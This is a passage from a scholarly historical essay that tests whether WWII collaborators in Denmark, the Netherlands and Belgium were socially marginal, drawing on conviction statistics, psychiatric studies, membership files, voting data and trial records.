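Djursaa also recorded each member's trade union, social, sports and political clubs, any honorary posts in them, and whether the member had a telephone, all of which bear directly on isolation. If Sartre and Arendt were right about people without ties, the members should have belonged to fewer associations than other Danes of their age, sex and occupation. Her 1980 report described a project still under way and gave no results on this point. Interpreting any results would also require a comparison, and she complained of being extremely short of comparable material from other Danish parties.

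Her one suggestion about isolation was that the growing share of women might partly reflect recruitment in closed circles, as party members became more isolated during the occupation. On this view, which reverses the usual order of events, people lost their other ties because they were Nazis and then brought in the wives, sisters and friends they still had.

*From Revenge to Probation Service*, Lyngholm and Lundtofte's study of about 100 convicted Danes, includes a case that shows how this could happen. "Jens", an apprentice in Copenhagen, came from a Nazi family and belonged to the party's youth organisation. His colleagues harassed him for it and the resistance threatened him. In 1944, at about 18, he joined Hipo, an auxiliary police force that worked closely with the Gestapo, and served as a guard and in the barracks kitchen. A psychologist who met him in 1945 could fairly have described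 him as cut off from society. But his isolation came from a political commitment he shared with his whole family, and a lack of ties can hardly explain that commitment.

### Whom the courts convicted

The Danish parliament passed a retroactive treason law within a month of the liberation. Lyngholm and Lundtofte describe the penalties as severe, with a minimum of four years in prison, the loss of civil rights and a restored death penalty. In June 1946 parliament reduced the minimum to two years and allowed release on probation. Pardons and reductions followed, and only 26 percent of the convicted served their full sentences.

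Danish prosecutors charged about 14,000 people, and the courts convicted 12,877 men and 644 women, according to Hurwitz and Christiansen. The courts sentenced 78 people to death, and the state executed 46 of them, all men. Norway, with a smaller population, punished more than three times as many people. Women made up 5 percent of the convicted Danes, compared with 35 percent of the Norwegians, mainly because Norway punished so many women only for belonging to the party.

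Danmarks Statistik's *Retsopgøret med landssvigerne* (1958) covered the age, birthplace, occupation and earlier crimes of the convicted, but Christiansen studied the men's lives in more detail. His first report, in 1950, covered just over 5,000 convicted men, and a book followed in 1955. He excluded the 1,114 men convicted only of economic collaboration, which left 11,763. From his sample of 5,152, he estimated how these 11,763 men divided by offence and background.

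Over half had served as soldiers (3,360) or as guards in Denmark (3,047). Another 1,156 had been guards abroad. Hipo, the German police and the Schalburg Corps (a Danish unit that carried out bombings and arson) each accounted for about 600 men, and another 616 people were informers. The 486 propagandists included Nazi leaders and recruiters. The remaining 1,212 were *Zeitfreiwillige*, members of South Jutland's German minority who had trained part-time to fight in case of an Allied invasion, though few saw action.

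Christiansen divided the men by their relation to the occupier. The German minority had ties of both nationality and ideology to Germany, and 25.4 percent of its men over 14 were convicted of treason. Danish Nazis had only the ideological tie, and 10.2 percent were convicted. The rate among all other Danish men was 0.4 percent, but this group was so large that it accounted for 5,607 of the convicted, compared with 3,379 Danish Nazis and 2,777 men from the minority.

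Almost half of the convicted men had thus been neither Danish Nazis nor members of the minority, and few of them can have filled in one of the forms that Djursaa sampled. About nine in ten Danish Nazis were not among the convicted. Collaborators from inside and outside the party also tended to do different work. Nazis made up three-quarters of the propagandists, but four-fifths of the guards who served abroad belonged to neither the party nor the minority.

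The table gives Christiansen's figures for a smaller set of men, as Hurwitz and Christiansen reproduce them. It splits the non-Nazis by the date they entered German service.

| | German minority | Danish Nazis | Non-Nazis, 1940–43 | Non-Nazis, 1944–45 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of men | 361 | 859 | 670 | 1,077 |
| Earlier conviction | 7% | 14% | 25% | 32% |
| Unemployed when recruited | 13% | 25% | 34% | 51% |
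| Unskilled worker | 6% | 17% | 26% | 33% |
| Lower class | 10% | 25% | 38% | 47% |
| Elementary schooling only | 44% | 44% | 62% | 71% |
| Parents separated or divorced | 2% | 8% | 13% | 12% |
| Born outside marriage | 4% | 11% | 15% | 18% |
| Large rise in income on recruitment | 22% | 24% | 20% | 43% |

Almost every sign of disadvantage becomes more common from left to right. The last row suggests why many of the late recruits took the work. More than two in five increased their income by over 70 kroner a week, and half of those had been unemployed.

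### Were they more criminal than other Danes?

Christiansen's work is reputed to have shown the opposite. In *Fra Fronten til Fængslet*, a study of 700 judgments on Danes in German service, Klüwer (2015) writes that Christiansen surprised many people by concluding that the collaborators were neither less intelligent nor more criminal than the rest of the population.

The table has no column for ordinary Danish men, but Christiansen and colleagues later estimated, in a calculation also included in the textbook, that 7.2 percent of all Danish men had a criminal conviction. Relative to that figure, the over-representation ratio is about 1 for the German minority, 1.9 for the Danish Nazis, 3.5 for the non-Nazis who entered German service in 1940–43 and 4.4 for those who did so in 1944–45. If each group is weighted by its real size, about 20 percent of the men convicted of collaboration had an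 earlier conviction, a ratio of 2.7.

Matching for town or countryside changes these ratios considerably. Probably at least 12 percent of men in the towns and at most 4 percent in the countryside had a conviction. If all the Danish Nazis in the table were townsmen, their ratio would fall to 1.2 or less, while that of the late non-Nazi recruits would still be as high as 2.7. The minority's ratio would rise to at least 1.8 if all its men came from the countryside.

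Convictions of Danish men roughly doubled between 1940 and 1943, so a man recruited in 1944 had lived through several years when men were more likely than usual to be convicted. This may explain some of the rise from 25 to 32 percent. The 7.2 percent benchmark dates from 1959 and includes men convicted in the wartime wave. The share of men with a record in 1940 was probably lower, which would raise the ratios for the early recruits.

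Klüwer's summary is therefore right about the German minority, at least on the national benchmark, doubtful for the Danish Nazis, and wrong about the Danes who served the Germans without being Nazis. Even in this last group, the most marginal, about 70 percent had no earlier conviction.

The men's low crime rate after prison may have helped their reputation. Seven or eight years after release, only 11 percent had committed an ordinary crime, whereas Christiansen would have expected 50 percent of ordinary offenders to do so. Among those with earlier convictions, 29.8 percent of the non-Nazis reoffended, against an expected 50 percent, and 12 percent of the Danish Nazis did, against an expected 40 percent.

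The men with no earlier record were more likely to offend than comparable Danes. Christiansen calculated the percentage expected to commit a crime in the period, given their age, place and class. The actual and expected figures were 0.9 and 0.8 percent for the German minority, 3.0 and 1.1 percent for the Danish Nazis, and 9.9 and 1.5 percent for the non-Nazis. Hurwitz and Christiansen suggest that prison harmed these men because they lost their standing, while men with a record gained status by counting as political prisoners. The difficulties that Lyngholm and Lundtofte found after release fit this explanation, since about two-thirds of the lesser offenders they followed had insecure or badly paid work. But men from all three groups went to prison, and only the non-Nazis offended so much more than expected afterwards. Some of them had probably been close to crime before the war without being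 caught.

### What the doctors found

Some contemporaries expected a psychiatric explanation. In *Adolf Hitlers mentalitet*, Helweg took it as agreed that Hitler was not mentally normal. The police and the prison service had begun examining Hitler's Danish helpers, and Helweg thought this showed that the authorities were considering whether an abnormal leader might have attracted an unusual number of abnormal followers.

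The examinations mostly did not confirm this. Hurwitz and Christiansen (1968), in the first volume of their textbook *Kriminologi*, report that Christiansen found no substantial excess of mental abnormality among his roughly 5,000 men as a whole. He had left out the worst offenders of the occupation, a small but dangerous group who may have been the most likely to be disturbed. He thought psychopathy and other disorders were more common among the informers. Danish informers mostly acted alone and had no firm connection to the organisations to which they sold or gave information. The picture of the disturbed loner has more support for informers than for any other type of Danish collaborator.

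In 1954 Mortensson published a closer psychiatric study of 255 convicted men. Eight percent had a diagnosis of "character insufficiency" (roughly what psychiatrists then called psychopathy), 4 percent of marked immaturity and 3 percent of defective intelligence. Mortensson concluded that the rate of mental deviation was presumably about the same as in the general population. The collaborators clearly differed from ordinary prisoners, since Christiansen and Georg Stürup made the same three diagnoses in 25, 10 and 9 percent of the 335 they examined in Danish state prisons.

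It is harder to say how closely they resembled other Danes. Mortensson described another 43 percent of the men as "conspicuous in character", meaning slightly odd but not abnormal. The figure was 24 percent among the state prisoners but 45 percent in a study of short-term prisoners in Copenhagen, which attributed its high number to an uncertain diagnosis and a more thorough examination. A mental category that depends so much on how thoroughly the men were examined is weak evidence about collaborators. The finding on intelligence is also limited, since 3 percent of 255 is about eight men. It gives no sign that collaborators were less intelligent than other Danes, so this half of Klüwer's summary still holds, though the evidence for it is modest.

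In one examination of convicted collaborators in the penal camps and Horsens state prison, the researchers drew a basic group by lot and then added prisoners whose behaviour had attracted attention. Any percentage that combines the two groups will overstate how common disorders were, so a low figure is more convincing than a high one.

### The people or the filter

The two records appear to contradict each other. Djursaa found that the party's class mix was unremarkable, but Christiansen found that the convicted men were poorer, less educated and more often in trouble with the law than Danes in general.

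Excluding the non-Nazis removes most of the contradiction, because they were never in the party's records. Among the convicted Danish Nazis, 25 percent were lower class. The two lowest classes on Svalastoga's scale also contained about 25 percent of Danish adults. If Christiansen defined the lower class the same way, the convicted Nazis were about as likely to be lower class as Danish adults in general, much as Djursaa's results would suggest.

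Selection by conviction probably does affect the figures for criminal records. The courts convicted only one Danish Nazi man in ten, mostly for armed or police service, and the men who volunteered for such work may not have been typical of the party. Among the convicted men, 14 percent had earlier convictions. If the other nine-tenths had them at the national rate of 7.2 percent, the share among all Danish Nazi men would be 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 7.2, or about 7.9 percent, and the ratio to the national rate would drop from 1.9 to 1.1. The true rate for the other nine-tenths is unknown. The party asked applicants about earlier convictions, but Djursaa tested a batch of the answers, found them unreliable and left them out.

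A comparison with Norway also suggests that the share of collaborators with earlier convictions depended on whom each country punished. In Norway, 7.9 percent of the men punished had an earlier conviction, compared with about 20 percent of the convicted Danes in Christiansen's study. The two countries may have counted convictions somewhat differently, but Norwegian collaborators are unlikely to have been so much more law-abiding by nature. The Norwegian law reached thousands of ordinary party members, whereas the Danish courts dealt mainly with men who had carried weapons or taken German pay.

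The filter cannot explain everything, because both sets of records show recruits' social status falling over time. Higher-status Danes joined the party early and working-class Danes later. Among the non-Nazis who entered German service, those recruited in 1944–45 were more often unemployed, unskilled and previously convicted than those recruited in 1940–43. The same courts convicted the early and late recruits under the same law, so the two groups probably did differ in background.

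Christiansen explained this by what he called group resistance, the disapproval that a group publicly expresses when someone breaks one of its norms. It is stronger when more people disapprove, feel more strongly and are better organised. As group resistance to an act grows, fewer people commit it, and a larger share of those who do are socially or mentally unusual, because they feel the disapproval less or are under greater pressure. Helping Germany met the least disapproval in the German minority, where a quarter of the men did so in criminal ways and few of these men had troubled backgrounds. It met the most disapproval among Danes outside the Nazi parties, where only one man in 250 committed such crimes, but signs of disadvantage were common among those who did. These signs became more common towards the end of the war, as the resistance movement won over most of the population.

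If Christiansen was right, how marginal collaborators are depends on their neighbours' attitudes, because the same act can attract ordinary people where neighbours accept it and outsiders where they condemn it. Hurwitz and Christiansen cite Swedish research from the 1940s that is consistent with this. Country people and women commit fewer crimes than city people and men, and Dahlberg found mental abnormality more common among rural offenders than urban ones, and among female offenders than male ones.

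The Danish evidence for the idea has weaknesses. Christiansen had no separate measure of disapproval and inferred its strength from general knowledge of the occupation. Money is another possible explanation. The share of non-Nazi recruits who gained a large rise in income doubled between the two periods, and a well-paid guard's job would attract unemployed men even if their neighbours disapproved. Both may have played a part, if disapproval kept away everyone who had another way to earn a living. Comparing men who took the same job at the same wage in 1941 and in 1944 would help to separate the two explanations.

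## The Netherlands and the view of Dutch Nazis as isolated opportunists

Dutch historians long described members of the NSB as opportunists who joined the party for jobs and favours and were shunned by almost everyone outside it. The claim that they were isolated bears directly on Sartre's and Arendt's versions of the marginality thesis.

Anton Mussert and Cornelis van Geelkerken founded the NSB in December 1931. *De electorale steun voor de Nationaal Socialistische Beweging in 1935 en 1939* (Flap and Tammes, 2008) reports that the party won 7.9 percent of the vote in the 1935 provincial elections but only 3.9 percent in 1939. The occupation revived the party, whose membership rose from about 27,000 in June 1940 to over 75,000 in the third quarter of 1941, according to *Dutch National Socialist Party (NSB) (in numbers)*, a summary by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war documentation.

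### Where the picture came from

Loe de Jong, who wrote the standard multi-volume history of the Netherlands in the war, and A. A. de Jonge, who published a history of Dutch National Socialism in 1968, attributed this growth mainly to opportunism. De Jonge allowed for a few muddle-headed idealists but thought most newcomers were after jobs. The sociologist G. A. Kooy wrote in 1964 that NSB members became almost completely isolated from the Dutch people. De Jong agreed, and added that joining usually meant losing one's friends and often split families.

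The evidence for isolation was thin. The government had barred civil servants from the party in 1933, and from 1936 the Catholic Church refused members the sacraments. Josje Damsma and Erik Schumacher, in *De strijd om Amsterdam* (2009), argue that historians assumed neighbours, relatives and shopkeepers had behaved as the elites did. Historians supported this assumption with brief references to propaganda or to a single SS man's diary. Kooy had looked more closely at ordinary life, but mainly in one town, Winterswijk.

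De Haan and Romijn, in *Nieuwe geschiedschrijving van de collaboratie*, trace the image to Theun de Vries's novel *W.A.-man* (1944), named after the NSB's paramilitary branch. From then on, writers portrayed the Dutch collaborator as a frustrated petty bourgeois who had lost social standing and took out his missed chances on his fellow citizens. Historians also borrowed terms such as sadism and a lack of conscience from the postwar trials, where lawyers had used the language of ordinary criminal law for the very worst offenders. Historians thus came to describe the typical NSB member in terms that had fitted a few murderers.

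### What members got and what they gave

Damsma and Schumacher used Amsterdam to test the view that Dutch Nazis were isolated opportunists. They read the local party's internal newspaper, *De Daad*, along with diaries, memoirs, police records and reports by the party's intelligence service. They also used the personal files of 45 members, which prosecutors had compiled from incriminating documents, letters and witness statements.

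Membership did bring material benefits. Members could keep their bicycles and radios when other people had to hand theirs in, and families with a son at the front often received extra food coupons. The party's growing role in local government created jobs, and some members took Jewish property for themselves.

But the party demanded a lot in return. In 1944, its Amsterdam district held 66 public meetings, 543 closed ones and about 350 social, film and discussion evenings. Members were supposed to sell the party's weekly in the street, in a city where opponents smashed NSB members' windows every week. Of the 45 members, at least 25 wore a party pin and at least 26 a uniform, and two-thirds sold the paper or collected dues. Newspaper sales in Amsterdam peaked in the spring of 1944, when anyone seeking only personal advantage had good reason to keep quiet. Damsma and Schumacher concluded that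 most people had joined from a mix of idealism, opportunism and social ties, and that idealism had mattered more than historians had assumed.

The study refutes the idea that members were mostly passive, but it is less decisive about their motives. A man who wanted a post at city hall had good reason to be seen in uniform, and by 1944 many members had no way back. The least committed may also have left by then. One shoemaker joined because he thought it might pay, refused to march or sit through meetings, and resigned within months under pressure from his group leader. People like him would have been rare among the active members of 1944 even if they had been common among the recruits of 1940. The sample is also small. Even if the 45 were chosen at random from Amsterdam members, a figure of around half could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction.

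The evidence on the late joiners is more damaging to the older view. Established members mocked those who joined after the invasion of May 1940 as "May beetles", but the files show that many had sympathised with the party for years and some had even worked for it in secret. As civil servants or churchgoers, they had been unable or unwilling to join earlier, so joining late was a sign that they had once had a secure position to protect.

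### At work, at home and in the shops

Damsma and Schumacher thought "isolation" was too crude a term and looked separately at how members dealt with outsiders in local government, among family and friends, in the street and in business. The same person could be an outcast in one setting and welcome in another.

One factory worker was the only NSB member both at his workplace and in his family. His workmates sent him notes threatening to hang him and threw a piece of iron at his head, and he often sat crying in the manager's office. His relatives, some of whom were hiding people from the Germans, went on seeing him as before. He never betrayed the Jews hiding at his brother-in-law's house, but he informed on the men who tormented him at work.

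Other members kept most of their old contacts. A housekeeper had worked for the same anti-NSB family for 40 years, and their relationship did not change when she joined the party. A student who was fairly active in the party went on living with his fiercely anti-German parents. A Protestant minister named Ekering recruited for the party and gave the Hitler salute outside his church after a wedding. Yet a member of the resistance visited him regularly and told his own parents to turn to Ekering if the Germans arrested their son.

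Some members did withdraw into the party, which offered choirs, brass bands, cycling trips, knitting clubs and a weekly swimming hour for women. The diary of an 18-year-old from an NSB family mentions almost no friends or relatives outside the party. He had plenty of company but was isolated from people who disagreed with him.

Damsma and Schumacher also cite research by Helen Grevers, who found that about 30 percent of collaborators received at least one letter of support from a non-member when they faced punishment. Grevers concluded from the letters that the suspect's actions had usually not ended the relationship. The letters are biased evidence, because former friends who had broken off contact had no reason to write. But they do show that a substantial minority of collaborators still had someone outside the party willing to vouch for them.

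Amsterdam may not have been typical. It had many NSB members but also many Communists and other determined opponents, and people in a big city can more easily keep their social circles apart. Damsma and Schumacher left open how far their results applied elsewhere. Damsma took up the wider subject in a doctoral dissertation, *Nazis in the Netherlands* (2013), a social history of Dutch collaborators during the occupation.

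### Lonely before joining, or because of it

A party member may have had few ties before joining or, like the Danish apprentice Jens, may have become isolated because of his politics. Only isolation before joining supports the marginality thesis. Flap and Tammes mention a family that chose the NSB long before the war and after some years knew only other members, because everyone else avoided them.

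Counting club memberships, as Djursaa planned to do in Denmark, would not necessarily show whether people were isolated before they joined a Nazi party. Dutch trade unions refused to admit NSB members, so low union membership among them would partly reflect this rule, unless the count covered only the time before each person joined the NSB.

Nearly all of Damsma and Schumacher's evidence comes from the occupation, so it shows only indirectly how well connected members had been beforehand. Most of the relationships that survived must have begun before the members joined. The housekeeper, for example, had ties to her employers long before she joined. But isolation during the occupation does not reliably show earlier isolation, since a member with no outside friends in 1943 might have had many in 1935.

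Little is known about recruitment, but according to Flap and Tammes, the life stories of eight Dutch SS volunteers and Kooy's study of Winterswijk both give the impression that early local activists recruited others through their personal networks. Kooy's two findings are compatible if members joined through people they knew and became isolated afterwards.

Postwar files tend to blur this sequence. Police and prosecutors wanted to establish what a suspect had done during the occupation, and had much less need to know whom he had socialised with in 1932. The historian Jan Julia Zurné has analysed more than 1,000 of the interrogations, most of them conducted by experienced police officers. Haverkamp (2026) reports in *Was opa fout in de oorlog?* that the written records leave out the questions, so a reply to a leading question can look like a spontaneous confession. A record might mention that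 a man had kept a forbidden radio but not explain why he had joined the NSB.

Suspects' statements about their motives are also unreliable, because many faced years in prison and poverty was a better excuse than belief in Nazism. In an interview with Willemse (2026), *In het CABR kom je niet te weten hoe fout je opa*, Zurné warns that an interrogation record alone cannot establish that someone collaborated because he was poor and felt trapped, however tempting that explanation is. Damsma and Schumacher add that a defendant was unlikely to tell a court that he had joined a treasonous party for companionship. The files may therefore exaggerate hardship and understate friendship, and both errors would make collaborators look more marginal than they were.

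### Who voted for the party

The NSB's records are a poor source on its members' occupations. Flap and Tammes write that its membership administration had never been in order, which makes it hard to repeat Djursaa's work on the Danish forms for the Netherlands. The founders and first followers came from well-to-do circles, and in 1935 the party's support in Amsterdam was markedly greater in wealthy neighbourhoods. As in Norway and Denmark, the people who built the movement do not seem to have been failures.

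Flap and Tammes studied votes instead. They compared about 1,000 municipalities in the provincial elections of 1935 and 1939. The 1939 results came from an unpublished handwritten notebook in the national statistics office's library. They measured wealth by the share of the workforce that paid national income tax. They also examined "pillarisation", the division of Dutch society into Catholic, Protestant and socialist communities with their own parties, unions and clubs. Their main measure was the combined vote of the four large parties that represented these communities.

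In the average municipality, the NSB won 6.3 percent of the vote in 1935. The table shows what the model implies for this share when one characteristic is ten percentage points above average and the others are average.

| Ten points more of | Implied NSB vote |
|---|---:|
| Workers paying income tax | 6.8% |
| Unemployed people | 6.9% |
| Newcomers in 1931–35, relative to population | 7.0% |
| Votes for the four pillar parties in 1933 | 4.8% |

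The NSB had more support in wealthier places and in places with more unemployment, although unemployment made little difference in wealthy places. The result for newcomers could fit a theory that uprooted people were drawn to the party. The result for pillarisation seems to fit Sartre and Arendt, since the party did worst where people were firmly attached to a community. But the NSB also had to win anyone who had voted for a Catholic or socialist party in 1933 away from a rival, so the pillarisation measure partly reflects how many votes were available.

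Flap and Tammes also measured something closer to everyday life, the tendency to marry within one's own church. If close communities protected people from the NSB, the party should have done worse where this tendency was strong. In 1939 this was true only for the Dutch Reformed, the largest Protestant church. Among Catholics and the stricter Orthodox Reformed, a stronger tendency went with a slightly higher NSB vote. This evidence is weak, because the marriage data came from the 1960 census and covered only men who had stayed in the same municipality since 1945, but it gives the theory little support.

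Election results by municipality do not show which individuals voted for the NSB. Suppose two towns have 1,000 voters each, 50 of them unemployed in the first town and 150 in the second. If the NSB wins 60 votes in the first and 70 in the second, it has done better where unemployment is higher, yet all its votes could have come from people with jobs. The NSB did win more votes in municipalities with more Jewish inhabitants, but Flap and Tammes think it unlikely that Jews voted for it. They are also unsure whether the newcomers voted for the party or established residents did so in reaction to them.

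Most people who voted for the NSB in 1935 were not members, since it received about 295,000 votes and had some 52,000 members. The last of these elections also took place more than a year before the invasion, and voting in a secret ballot required much less of a person than wearing the uniform in occupied Amsterdam.

### The Central Archive of Special Jurisdiction

The Central Archive of Special Jurisdiction (CABR), the main source of Damsma and Schumacher's 45 files, may hold better evidence about individuals. It contains the papers of the postwar investigations into collaboration, some 30 million pages. According to DutchNews.nl's *Names of Nazi collaborators online from 2025* (2023), the suspects included people who had belonged to the NSB, betrayed fellow citizens or fought in the German army.

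Estimates of the archive's size differ. In 2023 the Huygens Institute, which is helping to digitise it, put the number of suspects at about 300,000, whereas Haverkamp gives 425,000. Hell, in *Amendment to the Archives Act does not make government archives immune*, counts 485,000 files. Flap and Tammes put the NSB's membership at about 86,000 in October 1941, close to its peak. Even allowing for people who joined and left, most of the suspects had probably never been members, so a profile of everyone in the CABR would not describe the party.

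A name on the archive's list of suspects proves only that someone suspected that person. Quell (2025), in *New legislation will open WWII collaboration archive*, notes that the authorities never investigated many of the people listed. They investigated others but found no proof. The archive's papers also name victims, witnesses and suspects' children.

Until 2025, researchers who met certain conditions could access a file, but only by a suspect's name. The National Archives planned to put the first files online in January 2025 and make them searchable by word. Late in 2024 the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned that this would break European privacy law because the files contain information about living people. The government halted the plan, and only the list of names went online. The minister later extended the restrictions for another year from 1 January 2026, according to the official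 gazette, the Staatscourant (2025).

Since July 2025, visitors have been able to search the digitised files at the National Archives in The Hague, and several regional archives now offer conditional access. A bill before parliament would allow the minister to put the files online. The lower house was due to vote on it on 22 September 2026, and a month later Willemse reported that online publication was expected soon. Privacy law will still keep the files of living suspects off the internet.

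Word searches could mislead anyone testing the marginality thesis. A search for "unemployed" would find suspects whose interrogators wrote the word down, but would miss unemployed suspects who were never asked about work. A random sample of names, matched with prewar population and tax records, would be slower but much more informative. Zurné's recent study instead examines how many people were present at the interrogations and who spoke, and gives no count of the suspects' jobs, convictions or family ties.

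## Belgium and the unequal prosecution of its collaborators

Belgian military courts convicted about 53,000 people of collaboration, but only about one in twenty of them for economic collaboration. Belgian mines, steelworks and textile mills had filled German orders during the occupation, and the people who ran them were among the richest in the country. Trial files that mostly leave out these industrialists can make collaborators look poorer than they were.

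### The military prosecutors

The Belgian government in exile in London wanted to deter people from working for Germany. It hurriedly rewrote parts of the penal code to cover more acts and raise the penalties, and in May 1944 it gave collaboration cases to military courts. Dhondt and Huyse (1987), in *1944-1949 Repressie zonder maat of einde?*, describe how these courts worked. Two civilian judges, one of whom presided, sat alongside army officers. They tried four main offences: military, political and economic collaboration, and informing. There were 9 courts martial in September 1944 and 21 by early 1946.

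The military prosecutor had more power than any judge. He brought the charges, led the investigation and decided whether a case should go to trial, roles that ordinary Belgian procedure kept separate. His priorities therefore largely determined who appeared in the statistics.

*L’épuration des commissaires de police en Belgique après la Seconde Guerre mondiale* reports that the authorities dealt with about 400,000 files and the courts pronounced 53,005 convictions, or roughly one file for every 20 inhabitants and one conviction for every seven or eight files. The courts worked at an uneven pace. Dhondt and Huyse (1991), in *Onverwerkt verleden*, put the total at about 10,000 judgments by the end of September 1945, and the rate at about 1,700 a month from January 1946 to May 1947.

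### Few convictions for trade with the enemy

The jurist John Gilissen published the basic statistics in 1950–51, using the complete set of court files. The table gives his figures, as Dhondt and Huyse reproduce them. It leaves out people convicted in their absence and a smaller group with other combinations of offences.

| Type of collaboration | Convictions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Military | 19,592 | 44.0% |
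| Political | 10,840 | 24.4% |
| Political and military | 6,140 | 13.8% |
| Informing | 3,960 | 8.9% |
| Political and informing | 1,745 | 3.9% |
| Economic | 1,371 | 3.1% |
| Political and economic | 830 | 1.9% |

The two economic rows make up 4.9 percent of the total. In Denmark, almost 9 percent of the convicted men had committed only economic offences. In Norway, where prosecutors also struggled with such cases, economic treason was the most serious offence for about 7 percent of those punished. The low Belgian share does not necessarily mean that few Belgians had traded with the enemy, because Article 115 of the penal code covered deliveries of any kind of goods, and such deliveries were part of everyday business in an occupied industrial country.

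Dhondt and Huyse explain the leniency with the ambivalence theory. Criminal law is usually strict on theft and violence but more lenient on breaches of economic rules, because the victims are hard to identify, the offenders tend to be well placed, and officials fear that punishing people in key positions will harm society more than the crime did. By this reasoning, political collaborators should have been treated leniently too, since many of them also held good positions, but they weren't. Public anger cannot fully explain why the courts treated the two groups so unequally. Dhondt and Huyse suggest that the trials were also the last stage of a contest between the traditional political parties and supporters of a New Order, the authoritarian system that collaborationists wanted. Germany's defeat stripped the New Order's leaders of their legitimacy. Business leaders had mostly stayed out of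 the contest, so officials still treated them with the usual caution.

A more cynical explanation is that ministers and prosecutors tacitly agreed to spare the industrialists they needed for reconstruction. Prime Minister Achille Van Acker did want to avoid a confrontation with the industrialists while his government was building a new social system. But the chief military prosecutor, Walter Ganshof van der Meersch, gave priority to four cases against important suppliers of military goods, and in the spring of 1945 he clashed with the government over its plan to soften Article 115. His position weakened as political support for such trials shrank to the Communists and some of the Socialists.

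Many workers were reluctant to see their employers prosecuted, because a job in a working factory had offered some protection against forced labour in Germany. Alexandre Galopin, the head of Belgium's largest holding company, had helped set the rule that firms could fill German orders within limits, provided that profit was not the motive. In most provinces, the economic collaborators whom crowds attacked most often in 1944 and 1945 were innkeepers, grocers and other shopkeepers. At Morlanwelz, about fifty demonstrators broke into the house of a metalworks manager, but they were angry because he had informed on some of his workers.

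The few industrialists who stood trial were often those whose workers disliked them. One East Flemish shipbuilder, who was sentenced to eight years, had lengthened the working day, introduced Sunday work and closely supervised his yard. The employers in the files are therefore a poor guide to the others.

### Poorer than they were?

An invented example shows how selective prosecution can change a group's apparent profile. Suppose a country has 100 armed collaborators, of whom 80 are poor; 100 party officials, of whom 50 are poor; and 100 businessmen, of whom 10 are poor. Poor people make up 140 of the 300, or 47 percent. If the courts convict 60 of the armed men, 30 of the officials and 10 of the businessmen, without regard to wealth within each group, 64 of the 100 people convicted will be poor (48 + 15 + 1). Most of the collaborators in the court files will then be poor, although most collaborators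 in the country were not.

However, Ganshof also told prosecutors from the start not to pursue small economic collaborators or people who had volunteered to work in Germany. Most of the volunteers were presumably wage earners. If the invented country also had 300 volunteers, 285 of them poor, and the courts convicted none, poor people would make up 425 of 600 collaborators, or 71 percent. The files would now make collaborators look slightly richer than they were. So whether the Belgian files understate collaborators' wealth depends on whether voluntary workers count as collaborators. The files do understate it if "collaborator" means someone who fought, held office, informed or profited, which is closer to what the marginality thesis is about.

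### Those who only lost their rights

In September 1945 the government added a milder sanction, the civic purge. Military prosecutors drew up lists of people who had escaped conviction but had belonged to a collaborationist organisation or otherwise behaved unpatriotically, for example by owning a portrait of Hitler. Those listed lost their civil and political rights, usually for life, unless a civilian court struck them off or reduced the penalty. Prosecutors listed about 43,000 people. They added 20,000 of these in the first three months of 1946, apparently to stop them voting in the first postwar election. Just under half of the entries became final.

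To compare these people with those convicted, Dhondt and Huyse drew a random sample of 5,000 notices from the official gazette. The sample covered 3,643 convicted people and 1,417 who had lost their rights in the purge. The notices were short, but the sample's mix of offences closely matched Gilissen's (for example, 2.9 percent were economic, against his 3.1 percent).

Of the convicted, 12 percent were women, 34 percent were aged 16 to 25, and fewer than 8 percent were over 50. Of those punished in the civic purge, 32 percent were women, 19 percent were aged 16 to 25, and almost 20 percent were over 50. Applied to the national totals, these figures imply that the courts convicted about 6,500 women and the purge took away the rights of about as many. Nearly 60 percent of the people in the purge sample had belonged to the VNV, Rex or DeVlag, a Flemish organisation close to the SS. A historian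 who used only the court files would miss many of the women and older people who had joined a party without bearing arms. Such people made up much of the Norwegian total.

The 1987 study did not break down either group by occupation. Its age figures also understate the number of very young collaborators, because the youngest suspects went before the juvenile courts (François, 2017, *Jeunes collaborateurs durant la Seconde Guerre mondiale*). The age limit for these courts was 16 or 18 at the time of the offence.

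Prosecution varied by district and over time. In the Ghent district, prosecutors put 7.3 of every 1,000 inhabitants on the purge lists, compared with 2.6 in Tongeren, also in Flanders. Dhondt and Huyse could not tell whether Ghent had more collaborators or stricter prosecutors. Penalties for military collaboration became lighter. In late 1944, 89 percent of the sentences were for five years or more, but two years later only 18 percent were. Dhondt and Huyse rule out the explanation that the worst offenders were tried first, so a long sentence is not a reliable sign of serious collaboration.

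### Sax's 326 ordinary collaborators

In *Voor Vlaanderen, Volk en Führer*, Sax (2012) studied 326 trial files of rank-and-file Flemish collaborators. She first collected the same facts about each person to describe the group, a method called prosopography, and then looked for motives. The files contain statements by the accused and by neighbours, friends, colleagues and the local policeman. Men made up 88 percent, as in Dhondt and Huyse's sample. The share of people under 25 was far above the Belgian average, and most of the collaborators came from the lower social classes.

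In a review of Sax's book (2013), the historian Bruno De Wever points out several weaknesses in its sample. Sax sampled about 1 percent of convicted Flemish collaborators, but included only those who appeared before Dutch-language courts between October 1944 and April 1946, because later files contained less information. Minor offenders probably came to trial more often after that date. According to Dhondt and Huyse's figures, the courts martial had handed down only about half of their judgments for military collaboration by the end of March 1946.

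Sax also chose the same number of cases from each court. In Gilissen's count, Ghent issued 17.9 percent of all Belgian judgments and Turnhout 1.5 percent, so a Turnhout case would carry about twelve times as much weight as a Ghent one. The study would be hard to repeat with a better sample, because by 2013 the prosecutors-general were refusing access to the files of people who had since regained their rights. That left historians mostly with the most serious cases and those of people who died early.

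The class finding is hard to interpret without a comparison with other Flemings of the same age and sex. De Wever adds that the typical member of the armed resistance had the same profile, a young man of modest background. This suggests that youth and class are more closely linked to taking up a dangerous armed role than to choosing the German side.

Sax did compare collaborators with other Flemings by place of residence. A second sample, of 2,000 collaborators from a genealogical society's database, was spread across big cities, industrial areas and farming communities in the same proportions as other Flemings. This gives a ratio of about 1, although De Wever notes that the book says little about how the database was compiled.

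Sax divided the 326 by motive. In 40 percent of the files she found only ideological reasons, chiefly support for a New Order. In another 28 percent, she found such support alongside a personal problem that collaboration could solve, often a lack of money. The remaining 32 percent had only personal motives. Most of them wanted money, and they belonged to the weaker groups in society. Some were out of work, and others couldn't live on what they earned.

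Poverty was the safer plea in Belgium too, so it is striking that 40 percent of the sample showed no sign of a personal motive. This group, the largest in the sample, does not fit the picture of the failure who collaborated for a wage. According to De Wever, more than three-quarters of those with ideological motives also came from the lower classes, so belief was not confined to the well-off.

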